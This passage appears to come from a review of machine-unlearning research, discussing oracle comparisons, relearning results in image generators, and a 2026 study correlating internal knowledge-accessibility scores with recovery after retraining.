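Other versions recovered little because unlearning had damaged the whole model. Comparison with an oracle, a model retrained without the material, can help reveal such cases. In image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that every unlearned model of handwritten digits relearned the missing class less than the oracle did, while every unlearned model of celebrity faces relearned more. The digit models cannot have contained less information about the class than a model that never saw it, so something else must have made them resist relearning.

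*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports more encouraging results for internal measurements. Before retraining, it scored how accessible forgotten knowledge remained inside a model. This score correlated at 0.33 with later recovery, after controlling for behavioural forgetting and general performance. It helped predict how much a model would recover, but not which facts would return. This would make sense if, as earlier localisation studies suggest, unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. Reopening that route could then bring back facts that had individually shown no sign of being recoverable.
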